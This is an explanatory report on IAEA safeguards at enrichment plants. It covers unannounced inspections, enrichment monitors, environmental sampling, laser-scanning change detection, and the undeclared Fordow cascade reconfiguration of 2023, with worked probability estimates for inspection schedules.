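- **Notice:** inspectors can enter the cascade hall within about two hours of notifying the national authorities.
- **Frequency:** in 1985, before it had any practical experience of LFUA, the IAEA estimated that a plant would need 4 to 12 visits a year. By 2009, Durst and colleagues gave a range of 4 to 14.
- **Timing:** the state cannot predict the date, but some countries' arrangements exclude nights, weekends and holidays.
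- **Route:** inspectors follow an assigned path, and plant staff accompany them.
- **Activities:** inspectors may compare the hall with drawings and photographs, measure enrichment through pipe walls, wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, and seal certain valves and flanges. IAEA criteria also mention taking gas samples from the hall, but Durst and colleagues report that operators seldom allow this.

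An operator probably could not remove new pipework and restore the hall within two hours, but could easily reset a valve in that time.

The IAEA planned to set the frequency according to how long the operator would need to alter the cascade or its operation and then produce one SQ of HEU. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that time. Suppose that an undeclared arrangement remains in the hall for ten days before the operator removes it, and that inspectors choose the days of their $n$ annual visits at random. The chance that at least one visit falls within the ten days is

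$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{365}\right)^n$$

With four visits a year this is roughly one in ten, and with fourteen it is roughly one in three. The real chance of detection could be higher, because the operator may leave traces, or lower, because an inspector may overlook the change. A one-in-three risk may still deter a state that fears the consequences of exposure, but perhaps not if the state expects to have enough material for a weapon before anyone can respond.

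Limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) takes relatively little staff time. In the IAEA's 1985 example of a plant with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, twelve visits to the hall took 12 of the 116 person-days of inspection. Inspectors spent most of the rest measuring and counting uranium outside the hall.

Operators protect their secrets mainly by controlling what inspectors can see along the route. The casings hide the sensitive parts of the centrifuges, and staff can put up temporary curtains, cover instrument displays or switch them off from a central point. Operators and national authorities generally do not allow the IAEA to install surveillance cameras in cascade halls. *Radiation-Triggered Surveillance for UF6 Monitoring* (Curtis, 2015) reports one exception, Brazil's Resende plant, where inspectors make limited use of them. If an operator hides too much,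 the IAEA may be unable to reach a conclusion about the plant, and the matter could then go to the Board of Governors.

Curtis points out that the compromise also provided no measurement of gas flow inside the cascades and no clear way to detect excess production (the ordinary enrichment of undeclared feed). The project's participants thought that accounting outside the hall and LFUA inside would be enough to deter excess production at plants below 2,000 tonnes of separative work a year. Some newer plants are far larger, and the reference plant in the Princeton calculations has twice that capacity.

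### Evidence from the uranium itself

If an operator produces HEU, only some of the evidence will be in the plant's layout. The IAEA's 1985 list of likely anomalies includes changed piping and extra or rearranged points for storing, feeding or withdrawing gas. The other items concern the material. Inspectors might notice unusual flows or concentrations where gas enters and leaves, a radiation field that indicates HEU, or a change in the ratio of product to tails.

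#### Enrichment monitors on headers

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays that can pass through a pipe wall, so an instrument outside the pipe can estimate how much uranium-235 the gas inside contains. Inspectors can bring a portable monitor on an LFUA visit, and the IAEA has also used a permanently installed version that sends regular messages to Vienna. Both were designed to test only whether the gas in a product header is below the 20 per cent threshold for HEU. They can detect high enrichment even if the operator has achieved it with richer feed or existing valves and the pipework still looks as declared.

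The measurement is difficult because the very low gas pressure makes the signal weak and because uranium deposits inside the pipe emit their own gamma rays. The pass-or-fail test could also miss a plant that declares a maximum of 5 per cent but enriches uranium to 15 per cent, which would bring the state considerably closer to weapons material.

A newer instrument, the On-Line Enrichment Monitor, narrows the gap by measuring the actual enrichment. It calculates the total amount of uranium from the temperature and pressure of the gas, and combines this with the gamma signal. Goldston and colleagues envisage one on each feed, product and tails header of each unit in their reference plant, or 24 in all.

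A monitor measures only the gas in its own pipe. If the operator withdraws HEU through an undeclared branch upstream, the gas at the monitor may appear normal. Laughter and colleagues therefore require that inspectors be able to trace the pipe from the monitor back to the cascade, to check that all of the output passes the monitor.

#### Swipe samples

When uranium hexafluoride leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and leaves tiny solid particles of uranyl fluoride. Inspectors wipe surfaces in the plant, seal the samples in bags and send them to specialised laboratories that can measure minute traces. When safeguards begin at a plant, they take many samples to establish a baseline, which makes it easier to tell recent contamination from old. They return later to take random samples.

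Swipe samples can reveal HEU production that has already stopped, because particles can remain on nearby surfaces even if the operator puts every pipe back where it was. They do not give early warning, however, since laboratory analysis takes time and uranium that leaks during the first alterations to the piping is still at the plant's normal enrichment. A layout check can reveal those alterations before the plant produces any HEU.

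#### Cylinder weighing

Uranium enters and leaves the plant in large steel cylinders. Inspectors select some at random, weigh them and measure the uranium's enrichment with gamma detectors. They also measure the thickness of the cylinder wall with ultrasound, because a thicker wall absorbs more gamma rays. The IAEA's criteria call for a 50 per cent chance of detecting a discrepancy in arriving feed. Inspectors check the operator's scales, which have errors of about 0.01 per cent, with portable scales that have errors of 1 to 5 per cent.

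These measurements can detect diversion of declared uranium that even perfect photographs of the cascade hall would not show, for example if an operator has removed part of a cylinder's contents or replaced them with something else.

Inspectors could measure every declared cylinder and still miss excess production, because the operator could process an undeclared cylinder through declared equipment and report only the normal feed, product and tails. Curtis considers this the hardest case he examines. To detect it, the IAEA asks operators to enter cylinder movements promptly in an electronic "mailbox", a time-stamped record that they cannot alter afterwards. Inspectors arrive at short notice and compare the record with the cylinders they find. Curtis thinks these visits are too infrequent to replace continuous monitoring. A declared fab that processed undeclared wafers on its ordinary tools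 would present much the same problem.

### Detecting reconfiguration between visits

Goldston and colleagues propose monitoring the plant automatically and sending inspectors when several independent signals suggest a problem. One option is to combine enrichment monitors with scales at the feed and withdrawal stations, so the IAEA can follow the balance of uranium in each unit almost in real time. If an operator converted a unit, the instruments would register the interruption in normal flow. The operator would share control of the scales, however, so they also want flow meters under IAEA seal.

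A maintenance outage would produce the same signals, so Goldston and colleagues also propose sensors that would look for the physical work of reconfiguration:

- **Seals on existing ports.** The operator would declare all the sampling ports on the pipes, and inspectors would verify them and identify those that someone could use to reconnect cascades. Electronic seals would report any opening of these critical ports, and the operator would have to announce planned use. An unusual number of openings while a unit was supposedly down for maintenance would be a reason to send inspectors.
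- **Gas sensors.** Installing a new port would inevitably release some uranium hexafluoride. Its reaction with moist air also produces hydrogen fluoride, a gas that is easier to detect quickly than the uranium particles. Commercial laser systems can monitor the air along paths of more than 100 metres, so a few might cover a large area.
- **Cameras.** Software would compare the current view of the pipes with the verified arrangement and report a change or the presence of people without releasing the images. This would automate what inspectors do with their photo albums.
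- **Neutron detectors.** Cylinders with kilograms of highly enriched uranium hexafluoride emit many neutrons. Inspectors could carry detectors during LFUA visits, and Goldston and colleagues suggest more speculatively that robots could patrol between visits.

To protect commercial secrets, each instrument might send only two bits every six hours, one to show whether it was working and the other to show whether a person needed to check the plant. The IAEA would have little detail to judge an alarm by, so it would have to trust the instrument's threshold.

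This is one reason Goldston and colleagues insist on an "extraordinarily low" rate of false alarms. The reference plant's 24 enrichment monitors, each reporting every six hours, would send about 35,000 messages a year. If one in 10,000 were a false alarm, the IAEA would receive three or four a year, nearly as many as the four LFUA visits at the low end of the normal range. The other sensors would add to the total. Inspectors who repeatedly arrived to find nothing would disrupt the plant and damage the IAEA's credibility, and they might eventually respond less urgently to a real alarm.

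It isn't clear that the proposed sensors could achieve this. Goldston and colleagues acknowledge that gas sensors would have to distinguish a breach in the pipework from small releases during routine cylinder changes. Cameras have already caused a related problem in the areas where staff attach and remove cylinders. Curtis reports that movement triggers most IAEA cameras, so in a busy area they can generate thousands of files a month for inspectors to review. He suggests using radiation detectors to trigger the cameras only when a cylinder passes, but found no evidence that any centrifuge plant had such a system in 2015.

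By 2016, the IAEA had begun to deploy the On-Line Enrichment Monitor, including in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. The seals on critical ports, the hydrogen fluoride sensors and the cameras that would detect changed pipework were still proposals.

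## Laser scanning to record a plant and find changes

An inspector comparing a cascade hall with old photographs has to notice any change by eye, and cannot easily judge a pipe's width or length from a photograph. A laser scanner measures the position of every surface its beam reaches, often to within a few millimetres, and software can compare a later scan with an earlier one to find differences. The best-documented uses by nuclear inspectors are at a reprocessing plant in Japan, built to recover plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel, and at an underground repository in Finland. Much less is public about scanning at enrichment plants.

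### How a scanner records a room

A scanner sends out laser light and times the reflection. Light travels at a known speed $c$, so a reflection that returns after a time $t$ comes from a surface at distance

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

The time is halved because the light travels out and back. Light returns from a wall ten metres away after about 67 billionths of a second. To measure that distance to within a millimetre, the instrument has to time the light to within about 7 trillionths of a second. Many precise scanners avoid such fine timing by varying the beam's brightness in a regular pattern and measuring how far the returning pattern lags behind the outgoing one.

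The scanner also records where the beam was pointing, as a horizontal angle $\theta$ and a vertical angle $\varphi$. Together with the distance, these give the position of the point in three dimensions:

$$x = d\cos\varphi\cos\theta, \qquad y = d\cos\varphi\sin\theta, \qquad z = d\sin\varphi$$

The beam sweeps through millions of directions, producing a set of points called a point cloud. The points are further apart on distant surfaces. If neighbouring beams differ by a fiftieth of a degree, they hit a wall about 3.5 millimetres apart at ten metres and 17 millimetres apart at fifty, so a thin tube at the far end of a long hall may not show up.

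A scan from one position has gaps wherever one object hides another. Inspectors therefore scan from several positions and combine the results. Each scan has its own coordinates, centred on the scanner, so software has to find the rotation $R$ and the shift $s$ that make one scan fit another. A common method, iterative closest point, pairs each point $p_i$ in one scan with the nearest point $q_i$ in the other and looks for the values that minimise

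$$\sum_i \lVert Rp_i + s - q_i \rVert^2$$

The software moves the scan accordingly, pairs the points again and repeats until the fit stops improving. The scans must overlap, and the software needs a roughly correct starting position, or it may settle on a wrong fit. In a hall with hundreds of identical centrifuges, a scan shifted by exactly one machine could fit almost as well as the correct one.

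### Testing for a change

*Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, by Jung, Lebrun and colleagues, describes how the IAEA uses these models. Inspectors first make a reference model, scanning at the highest resolution they can get and from enough positions to cover hidden areas. They check it against the operator's drawings or computer model. Without this check, later scans could show that the plant had stayed the same but not that it had ever matched its declaration.

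On a later visit, inspectors scan the area again. They can use a different scanner and put it in a different place. The software calculates how far each part of the new scan is from the reference and logs the location of each difference larger than a threshold the inspector sets.

The test itself is simple. For a point $p$ in the new scan and a reference surface $S$, the software finds the distance to the nearest part of the surface:

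$$D(p) = \min_{q \in S} \lVert p - q \rVert$$

It flags the point if $D(p)$ exceeds a threshold $T$. Jung and colleagues leave the threshold to the inspector, but the errors in the measurements suggest a sensible value. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, which gives

$$T = k\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{align}}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ are the typical errors of the two scans, $\sigma_{\text{align}}$ is the typical error in fitting them together, and $k$ is a safety factor.

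Suppose that both scans have errors of 2 millimetres and the alignment has an error of 3 millimetres. The square root is then about 4.1 millimetres, and with $k = 3$ the threshold is about 12 millimetres. An operator mounts a new pipe, 30 millimetres wide, against a wall. A scanner facing the wall records the front half of the pipe, which stands between 15 and 30 millimetres from the old surface, so the software flags that entire half. If the operator had only moved an existing pipe by 8 millimetres, the software would have flagged nothing.

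Now suppose the inspector makes the second scan while walking, with a measurement error of 20 millimetres and an alignment error of 10 millimetres. The threshold rises to about 67 millimetres, and the software misses the new pipe. Averaging over neighbouring points would reduce the random errors but not the alignment error, which shifts a whole patch of points together. Even with perfect averaging, the alignment error would keep the threshold at 30 millimetres, the full width of the pipe.

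The safety factor also determines the number of false alarms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.27 per cent of unchanged points exceed a threshold with $k = 3$, or 27,000 in a scan of ten million. Raising $k$ to 5 would reduce this to about six, but would increase the threshold in the first example from 12 millimetres to 21. In practice, an inspector can ignore isolated points and look for clusters shaped like a pipe or a valve.

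The test is better at finding added objects than missing ones. If the operator removes a pipe, the new scan shows the wall behind it. When the reference already contains that wall, every new point lies close to a reference point and the software flags nothing. To find the missing pipe, the software has to repeat the test in reverse, from the reference to the new scan. The reverse test will also flag any surface that a trolley or ladder blocked during the new scan, so the inspector has to determine whether each flagged surface was removed or only hidden.

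### The Rokkasho reprocessing plant

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, developed the IAEA's scanning system, which it called the 3D laser range finder, at Ispra in Italy and built the first prototype in 2002. The IAEA used it mainly because the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan was far more complicated than anything inspectors had previously checked by hand. *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009) describes the work there, based partly on the experience of former IAEA inspectors.

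The inspectors began by reviewing the design on paper in the mid-1990s, at the operator's office in Tokyo. Construction began in 1996. Many of the process buildings have as many as four basement levels, so inspectors checked the depth of the excavations before the builders poured concrete, to rule out undeclared rooms. They visited about every three months at first, then every month once installation of pipes and vessels began. Until 2002 they used tape measures, hand-held laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. These tools worked well enough for walls and floors but much less well for the process cells, which are rooms densely packed with vessels and pipes.

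The scanner had a range of 50 metres, later 80, and could record details to about a millimetre. Inspectors used it to check the outside dimensions of vessels and the routes and connections of pipes. They scanned the cells and then checked the data on a computer in their office at the plant, where they could measure any object in the model. Software could compare two scans of the same cell for major changes, but inspectors had to compare the scans with the operator's drawings by eye. This meant reading electrical, mechanical, structural and piping drawings, and many inspectors had no engineering training.

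Durst and colleagues report several other practical problems:

- Vessels and pipes blocked the beam, so inspectors had to scan from several corners of a cell, and some models remained incomplete.
- Construction went on around the clock, and scaffolding and tarpaulins often covered what inspectors had come to scan.
- Combining the scans of a complicated cell took considerable time. If inspectors had not noted where the scanner stood, they found it very hard to fit the scans together afterwards.

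Even an incomplete scan contained more detail than an inspector could record by observation and drawing. Rokkasho is good evidence that scanning can document a very complex plant during construction, but much weaker evidence that it would work with an operator who is hiding something. The company had its own safeguards coordination team and sent an expert to work at the IAEA in Vienna at no cost to the agency, and inspectors could plan their scans around the construction schedule.

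The method spread slowly. *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) reported that the IAEA had only three of the scanners, one of them permanently at Rokkasho. It estimated that about 40 of the roughly 250 inspectors had learned to use the system and that perhaps 30 of those still worked at the agency. Most design verification still relied on hand tools, drawings and eyesight. *New Tools for Facility Change Detection through 3D-Sensing for IAEA Safeguards* (Hall and Duchene, 2015) reported that inspectors used the scanner only "in limited circumstances" because it was expensive and cumbersome.

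Cost has probably become less of an obstacle since 2009, when a new laser scanning unit for the IAEA would have cost about 200,000 dollars. According to Mark (2019), the small commercial scanner that recorded the Halden research reactor in Norway in 2018 cost about 170,000 kroner, very roughly a tenth as much, although it was less precise.

### The Onkalo repository

Onkalo is a network of tunnels in granite, about 450 metres underground, where the Finnish company Posiva plans to dispose of used fuel from nuclear power plants. The fuel contains plutonium, so inspectors want to be sure that nobody has dug an undeclared tunnel or chamber that could help remove it. Posiva (2026) aims to be ready to start disposal during 2026, so inspectors have been able to record the tunnels before any fuel arrives.

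Inspectors have used laser scanning at the repository since 2014. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) reviews the first ten years. Its authors work for the JRC, the Commission's energy department and the IAEA, which developed or use the system. After each stage of excavation, a high-precision scanner in a fixed position records the new section of tunnel. Inspectors verify the section and add it to the reference model, which grows with the repository. For later checks, they use a mobile scanner and compare its results with the reference model.

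The two kinds of scanner suit these jobs because a poor reference scan weakens every later comparison, while a repeat visit has to cover a lot of tunnel quickly. The mobile version is a backpack with a rotating laser scanner, a panoramic camera and a motion sensor. *Sensor Tracking and Mapping (STeAM)* (Sanchez Belenguer, Taddei and colleagues, 2018) explains its software. The scanner makes 12 scans a second, and the software fits each one to those before it to work out where the wearer has walked. This works without satellite signals, which would not reach the tunnels.

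Small errors accumulate. A ten-minute walk produces 7,200 scans, and if each fit were wrong by a tenth of a millimetre in the same direction, the end of the map would be 72 centimetres out of place. The software reduces this drift by recognising places the wearer has already visited. It divides the route into short overlapping sections, treats each as rigid, and shifts them until the repeated places match as closely as possible.

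During a repeat inspection, the software avoids most of this problem by fitting each new scan directly to the stored reference. A tablet shows the result as the inspector walks, with unchanged points in green and changed ones in red. The software can also remove people and vehicles from a finished map, because a moving object leaves points in places that are empty in the next scan.

In a demonstration for Euronews' *Nuclear inspection* (2018), JRC scientists compared experimental data from Onkalo with a map made several years earlier. A tunnel and a door appeared in red because neither had existed when the JRC made the older map. Both changes are large, so the demonstration does not show how small a change the system can reliably find. The JRC put the backpack's accuracy at two centimetres, which is ample for a tunnel but could be too coarse for narrow pipework.

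#### Published figures for accuracy and time

The fixed scanners are much more accurate than the backpack, though the published figures are not strictly comparable. Some are for a single measurement, while others include the error in placing the scan on a survey grid. SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company, counted that error when it scanned a tunnel at its Äspö site and laid the scan over the planned tunnel shape.

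| Scanner | Place | Published accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D laser range finder, fixed | Rokkasho | About 1 mm | Durst and colleagues |
| Fixed scanner tied to a survey grid | Äspö | Better than 5 mm | SKB |
| Small commercial scanner, fixed | Halden | 5 mm | Mark |
| Backpack | Onkalo | 20 mm | Euronews |

The best figures for working time come from Halden, where engineers were documenting the reactor, not looking for violations. They made 10 to 20 scans per floor, each taking three to five minutes. A floor took one and a half to two hours, followed by some hours of processing. The engineers noted that they needed to scan the details under tanks and pipes, which overhead views do not show.

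In a 2015 LIDAR Magazine article, Erik Wolfart of the JRC said that an inspection with fixed scanners had taken eight inspectors a week, and that he expected two people with the backpack to do it in a day. That would reduce the work from about 40 person-days to two. However, he was speaking before the first inspection with the backpack, and the sales director of the company that made the backpack's laser sensor wrote the article. The article does not name the facility, but the JRC had developed the backpack especially for underground repositories.

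Repositories are also unusually well suited to this method. An operator has to remove rock to create an undeclared tunnel, which is a large change and almost impossible to reverse. The tunnel walls are mostly bare during construction and do not move. A cascade hall has far more small parts, and an operator could make a significant change by adding a short length of pipe.

### Scanning in centrifuge halls

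There seems to be no detailed public account of a laser scan inside an operating cascade hall. Inspectors use laser scanners at some newer enrichment plants, but they could be scanning the building during construction, or the areas where staff handle cylinders. Cascade halls may have been scanned without any public record, because both the IAEA and the operators have reasons to keep such work confidential.

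Several published projects come close. Idaho National Laboratory developed software that aligns two digital photographs and highlights the differences, and the 2009 workshop used an altered picture of a cascade hall as an example. But the software compares flat images and does not measure distances. Bean and colleagues also suggested mapping the site of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant with a vehicle-mounted scanner. *OVS* (2007) describes the JRC's system for this, which records buildings and their surroundings but would not show how the cascades inside are connected.

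*Combining Measurements with Three-Dimensional Laser Scanning System and Coded Aperture Gamma-Ray Imaging* (2011) describes the closest case. Researchers used a laser scanner and a gamma-ray camera together in an operating facility with a complex layout and uranium at different enrichment levels. They produced a model of the facility that also showed where the radioactive material was. The description could fit an enrichment plant or a plant that makes fuel from uranium at several enrichment levels.

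There is no obvious technical reason a scanner would fail in a cascade hall. The header pipes that inspectors care about are usually large enough to record. Identical machines could make the scans hard to align, but inspectors could put up markers at surveyed points. Secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle. Operators generally refuse surveillance cameras in these halls, and a scan gives precise dimensions as well as a picture.

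### What a scan cannot show

#### Hidden surfaces and unknown equipment

Bean and colleagues point out that a laser scanner shows only what an inspector could already see. A pipe inside a wall, under a floor or behind a panel doesn't appear in the scan. A scan may show where a pipe enters a wall, so the inspector knows where to ask for access, but it can't show what the pipe connects to on the other side.

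Other instruments can find some hidden objects. Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into a floor or wall and records the echoes from buried structures. Jung and colleagues report that it reaches depths of up to 15 metres in dry sand, granite or concrete, but sometimes less than one metre in wet clay. Infrared cameras can show pipework, even through some walls, if it is warm or cold enough compared with its surroundings.

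A complete scan of an object's surface may still not reveal what the object does. In *Eyes On the Ground*, Brost, Little and colleagues (2018) describe trying to develop a tool at Sandia National Laboratories that would measure an unfamiliar piece of equipment and suggest its function. They decided this was infeasible because important features are inside the equipment, a large system may extend through several rooms, inspectors have little time for complicated scans, and operators may forbid some measurements. They concluded that an inspector's tool should start with a model of the facility that includes the function of its parts, because measurements yielded little without one. In design information verification, scanning therefore adds precision to a good declaration, but inspectors still need the declaration.

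#### Legitimate changes

Staff at any working plant replace pumps, add cable trays, park equipment in corridors and put up scaffolding, and a scanner with millimetre accuracy can register all of these changes. Bean and colleagues listed the ability to pick out the changes relevant to safeguards as one of inspectors' greatest needs, since inspectors would otherwise waste time on the rest.

Inspectors can use their list of essential equipment to set a low threshold near product headers and feed points, and a higher one near offices and lighting. They can also check each difference against the modifications the operator has reported. An unreported new branch on a header needs an explanation.

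Legitimate changes also make the reference out of date, and unless inspectors update it, the list of old differences grows with every visit. They have to investigate each change before adding it, because once a suspicious connection is part of the reference, the software will treat it as normal on later visits and will flag its removal instead.

#### Custody and commercial secrets

The comparison is only as trustworthy as the reference file. An operator able to alter it could add a planned pipe before installing the pipe in the hall, and the next comparison would show no change. Inspectors therefore need control of the data, but the operator has good reasons not to release it.

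At Rokkasho, the scans were almost as detailed as photographs and showed commercially and militarily sensitive parts of the design. The company and the Japanese authorities made sure inspectors did not take a hard disk back to Vienna, and inspectors did all the analysis on site. They also stored the operator's drawings there, in locked cabinets under a joint seal. Durst and colleagues thought the sensitivity of the data could limit the use of scanning elsewhere.

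Keeping the file at the plant under joint seal protects the operator's secrets but prevents IAEA headquarters from examining it. The IAEA could detect tampering with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered even slightly. It could keep the hash in Vienna and recalculate it at the plant before each comparison, without removing any of the design. The IAEA could not recover the original file from the hash, so it would also need a sealed backup. The hash also would not help if the operator had deceived inspectors during the first scan.

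The operator could also limit what the file contains. Inspectors might record the headers in detail and leave other areas blank or at low resolution, which Brost and colleagues allow for in their model. Each blank area would protect a secret, but the operator could also make changes there that inspectors could not find by comparing scans.

#### Valves, pipe contents and software

A laser scan shows very little about how a plant is running. It might show the angle of a hand-operated valve lever, but many valves have a motor in a closed housing and look the same whether open or shut. A scan is also no better than a photograph at detecting that the operator reset a lever before the visit.

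A scan also does not show what is inside a pipe, but a gamma-ray camera used with the scanner can show which pipes contain radioactive material. Bean and colleagues report that, in laboratory tests, this combination located a radioactive source hidden in piping, and they thought researchers might develop it further to detect HEU. The gas in a cascade gives only a weak signal, so a permanent enrichment monitor on a header is likely to be more useful for detecting HEU there.

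A laser scan cannot detect a change in software. A control cabinet looks the same after its operator loads new instructions, whether they change the flow through an enrichment cascade or the recipe for a fab's next wafer.

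## The undeclared change at Fordow in 2023 and inspectors' access since

In January 2023, IAEA inspectors found that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades at its underground Fordow plant without declaring it. Few such cases are public. The agency's reports on this one give exact dates, so outsiders can see how quickly design verification worked and how much depended on when inspectors visited.

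### From the November declaration to the January letter

Iran had been enriching uranium in one wing of Fordow since November 2019. By late 2022 the wing contained six cascades of IR-1 centrifuges, Iran's oldest model, and two cascades of the more advanced IR-6, each with 166 machines. Iran had been running the two IR-6 cascades separately, and the plant produced uranium enriched to 5 or 20 per cent.

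In a letter the IAEA received on 19 November 2022, Iran announced that it would produce uranium enriched to 60 per cent at Fordow, according to the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Iran also updated its design information questionnaire to describe a new mode, in which the two IR-6 cascades would operate as an interconnected pair fed with uranium enriched to 5 per cent. Inspectors examined the questionnaire on 20 November and found the cascades already running in the new mode when they checked the hall two days later.

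The agency therefore had three days' notice of a step from 20 to 60 per cent enrichment. It reminded Iran to report changes early enough for inspectors to adjust their methods. On 25 November it also told Iran that it would check Fordow more often and more intensively, according to its follow-up report of 29 November.

The IAEA's report of 1 February 2023, which has the same title as the November one, covers what happened next:

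- **16 January:** inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow. Later that day, Iran connected the two cascades in a different way.
- **21 January:** inspectors came back unannounced and found connections "substantially different" from the declared mode.
- **23 January:** the agency wrote that Iran should have declared the change before making it, and asked for an updated questionnaire.
- **25 January:** Iran supplied the update, and inspectors examined it and verified the plant's design.

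The undeclared arrangement had run for five days when inspectors found it, and for nine by the time they had an accurate baseline again. Iran supplied the date of the switch, which is consistent with the timing of the inspectors' visits. If the earlier visit found the declared arrangement, the change happened between 16 and 21 January.

The IAEA's next quarterly report, dated 28 February 2023, gives 25 February as the date of the updated questionnaire, but a report issued on 1 February had already described an update. Iran probably submitted two, since the 25 February version also covered centrifuges planned for the plant's other wing.

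The feed stayed at 5 per cent and the declared product at 60 per cent, so weighing cylinders and measuring their enrichment would probably not have revealed the change. Inspectors could recognise it because they could compare the arrangement in use with the declared one. The agency did not explain in these reports what revealed the change, which could have been a pipe, a valve position or an instrument reading.

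### Flexible pipework

One of the two IR-6 cascades had modified sub-headers, which are shared pipes that each serve part of a cascade. The IAEA noted that the modifications would let Iran change the cascade's operating configuration more easily. Iran had installed similar equipment at its pilot plant at Natanz, where one production line could run either as parallel cascades or as a single cascade.

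The January switch moved production of the 60 per cent product from the IR-6 cascade without the modified sub-headers to the one with them. The IAEA did not say whether staff had to move any pipes, but staff completed the switch after inspectors had been in the plant earlier that day, which suggests that at least the final step took only hours.

Hardware like this weakens a layout baseline because the same layout can be operated in several ways. Ten independent connections with two positions each have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combined settings, although most would probably be useless.

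Inspectors who know that a cascade is flexible can ask the operator to declare every mode it intends to use. They can also seal the connections that those modes do not need and visit more often.

### Iran's reply and the agency's answer

Iran denied doing anything undeclared. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, said Iran had told the agency about the 60 per cent enrichment in November and that the questionnaire covered every mode the plant used, according to World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations*. The ministry added that nothing at the time of the January inspection contradicted the questionnaire.

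France, Germany, Britain and the United States called Iranian claims that the change had been an error "inadequate". Those claims fit poorly with Iran's other explanation, that the questionnaire already covered the new connections, because in that case there was no error.

The IAEA did not accept Iran's position. In its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), issued on 4 March, it maintained that Iran had made a significant change to the declared design without telling the agency in advance, contrary to Article 45 of its safeguards agreement. The complaint did not rest on modified Code 3.1.

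The questionnaire is confidential, so outsiders cannot compare it with what inspectors found, but the agency's account is more convincing. Its inspectors had read the questionnaire and checked the hall against it in November. Iran also supplied an update that reflected the new mode. This would have been unnecessary if the old version had covered that mode, although Iran may have just wanted to end the argument.

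The dispute may have been about how specific a declaration has to be. Iran had declared that the two cascades would be interconnected and had named the feed and the product, all of which remained true after 16 January. The agency could object only because it read the declaration as also specifying how the cascades were connected. If the questionnaire had been vaguer, inspectors would have had no grounds to object to the same piping.

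### The particles at 83.7 per cent

On 22 January, the day after they found the change, inspectors making a monthly check at Fordow took environmental samples at the point where staff sample the product. The laboratory found particles containing up to 83.7 per cent uranium-235, far above the declared 60 per cent. The agency asked Iran to explain.

Iran answered on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred". It suggested that they happened when 60 per cent production began in November or when a feed cylinder was replaced. On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November, and the laboratory found its contents were enriched to no more than 60 per cent.

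The cylinder result makes sustained production at the higher level unlikely, at least of material that went into that cylinder. It says little about a brief fluctuation. Inspectors had verified about 19.2 kilograms of product by mid-February. If 100 grams of it had been at 83.7 per cent and the rest at 60, the average would have risen by

$$\frac{0.1}{19.2} \times (83.7 - 60) \approx 0.12$$

percentage points. The result also could not show whether someone had withdrawn a small amount before it reached the cylinder.

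The agency closed the matter in May 2023. It had assessed that the information was "not inconsistent with Iran's explanation" and had no further questions "at this stage", according to a confidential report quoted in The National's *Iran has resolved two inquiries from inspectors, IAEA report says* (2023). This assessment is weaker than a finding that the explanation was true. France, Germany and Britain later described both the particles and the undeclared change as "particularly concerning" in a statement to the Board, which Britain published as *Safeguards agreement with Iran*.

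Iran's explanation came 29 days after inspectors took the samples, whereas they had recognised the changed connections during the visit itself.

### Why the date of the next visit matters

Iran made the change just after an inspection, when a cheating operator would want to. Nobody has shown that Iran chose the timing for this reason. How much an operator gains from this timing depends on how inspectors schedule their visits.

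Suppose first that inspectors come at fixed intervals of $T$ days. An operator who makes a change just after a visit can use it for all $T$ days before the next one. If the operator doesn't time the change around visits, it falls at a random point in the interval and lasts $T/2$ days on average before inspectors arrive.

Now suppose that visits come at random, at an average rate of $r$ per day, and that past visits give no clue to the next one. In a very short time $dt$, the chance of a visit is $r\,dt$. If $D$ is the expected wait, then

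$$D = dt + (1 - r\,dt)\,D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{1}{r}$$

The answer is the same whenever the operator acts. The chance that inspectors arrive within $t$ days is $1 - e^{-rt}$.

Both schedules average one visit every 30 days. They compare as follows for an operator who departs from the declared arrangement just after a visit and restores it later.

| How long the change lasts | Chance of a visit, fixed schedule | Chance of a visit, random schedule |
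|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0% | 15% |
| 10 days | 0% | 28% |
| 40 days | 100% | 74% |
| 60 days | 100% | 86% |

The average delay for this operator is 30 days under both schedules. Random visits remove the period when the operator can be sure no inspector will come, but they occasionally leave a very long gap between visits. Against an operator who ignores the schedule, random visits are worse because they raise the average delay from 15 days to 30.

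At Fordow, the IAEA combined a monthly check, which limits the longest gap between visits, with unannounced inspections in between. If the unannounced visits came at random, every ten days on average, and the monthly check came every thirty, an operator who acted just after a monthly check could expect about 9.5 days before the next visit and never more than 30. Real visits are less random than this calculation assumes. Because staff are limited, inspectors rarely return the next morning, so an operator who has just seen them leave can reasonably expect a day or two without a visit.

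Inspectors returned to Fordow after five days. With 12 random visits a year, the chance of a visit that soon would have been about 15 per cent. The agency may have been lucky, but it seems more likely that it was visiting much more often, since it had stepped up its inspections after the November announcement. It did not publish the new frequency.

A five-day delay was short enough for this plant. Since November, Fordow had produced an average of at most about 0.09 kilograms of uranium-235 a day in its 60 per cent product, so five days' output was less than half a kilogram, or about 2 per cent of one SQ. The converted commercial unit in the Princeton scenario, making 17 SQ a month, would have produced nearly three SQ in the same time.

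The IAEA concluded that the events "clearly indicate" its ability to detect and report changes in time. That conclusion is fair for a change the operator left in place, but if Iran had restored the declared connections on 20 January, the inspectors who arrived the next day might have found only the particles.

### Cameras, air strikes and access since

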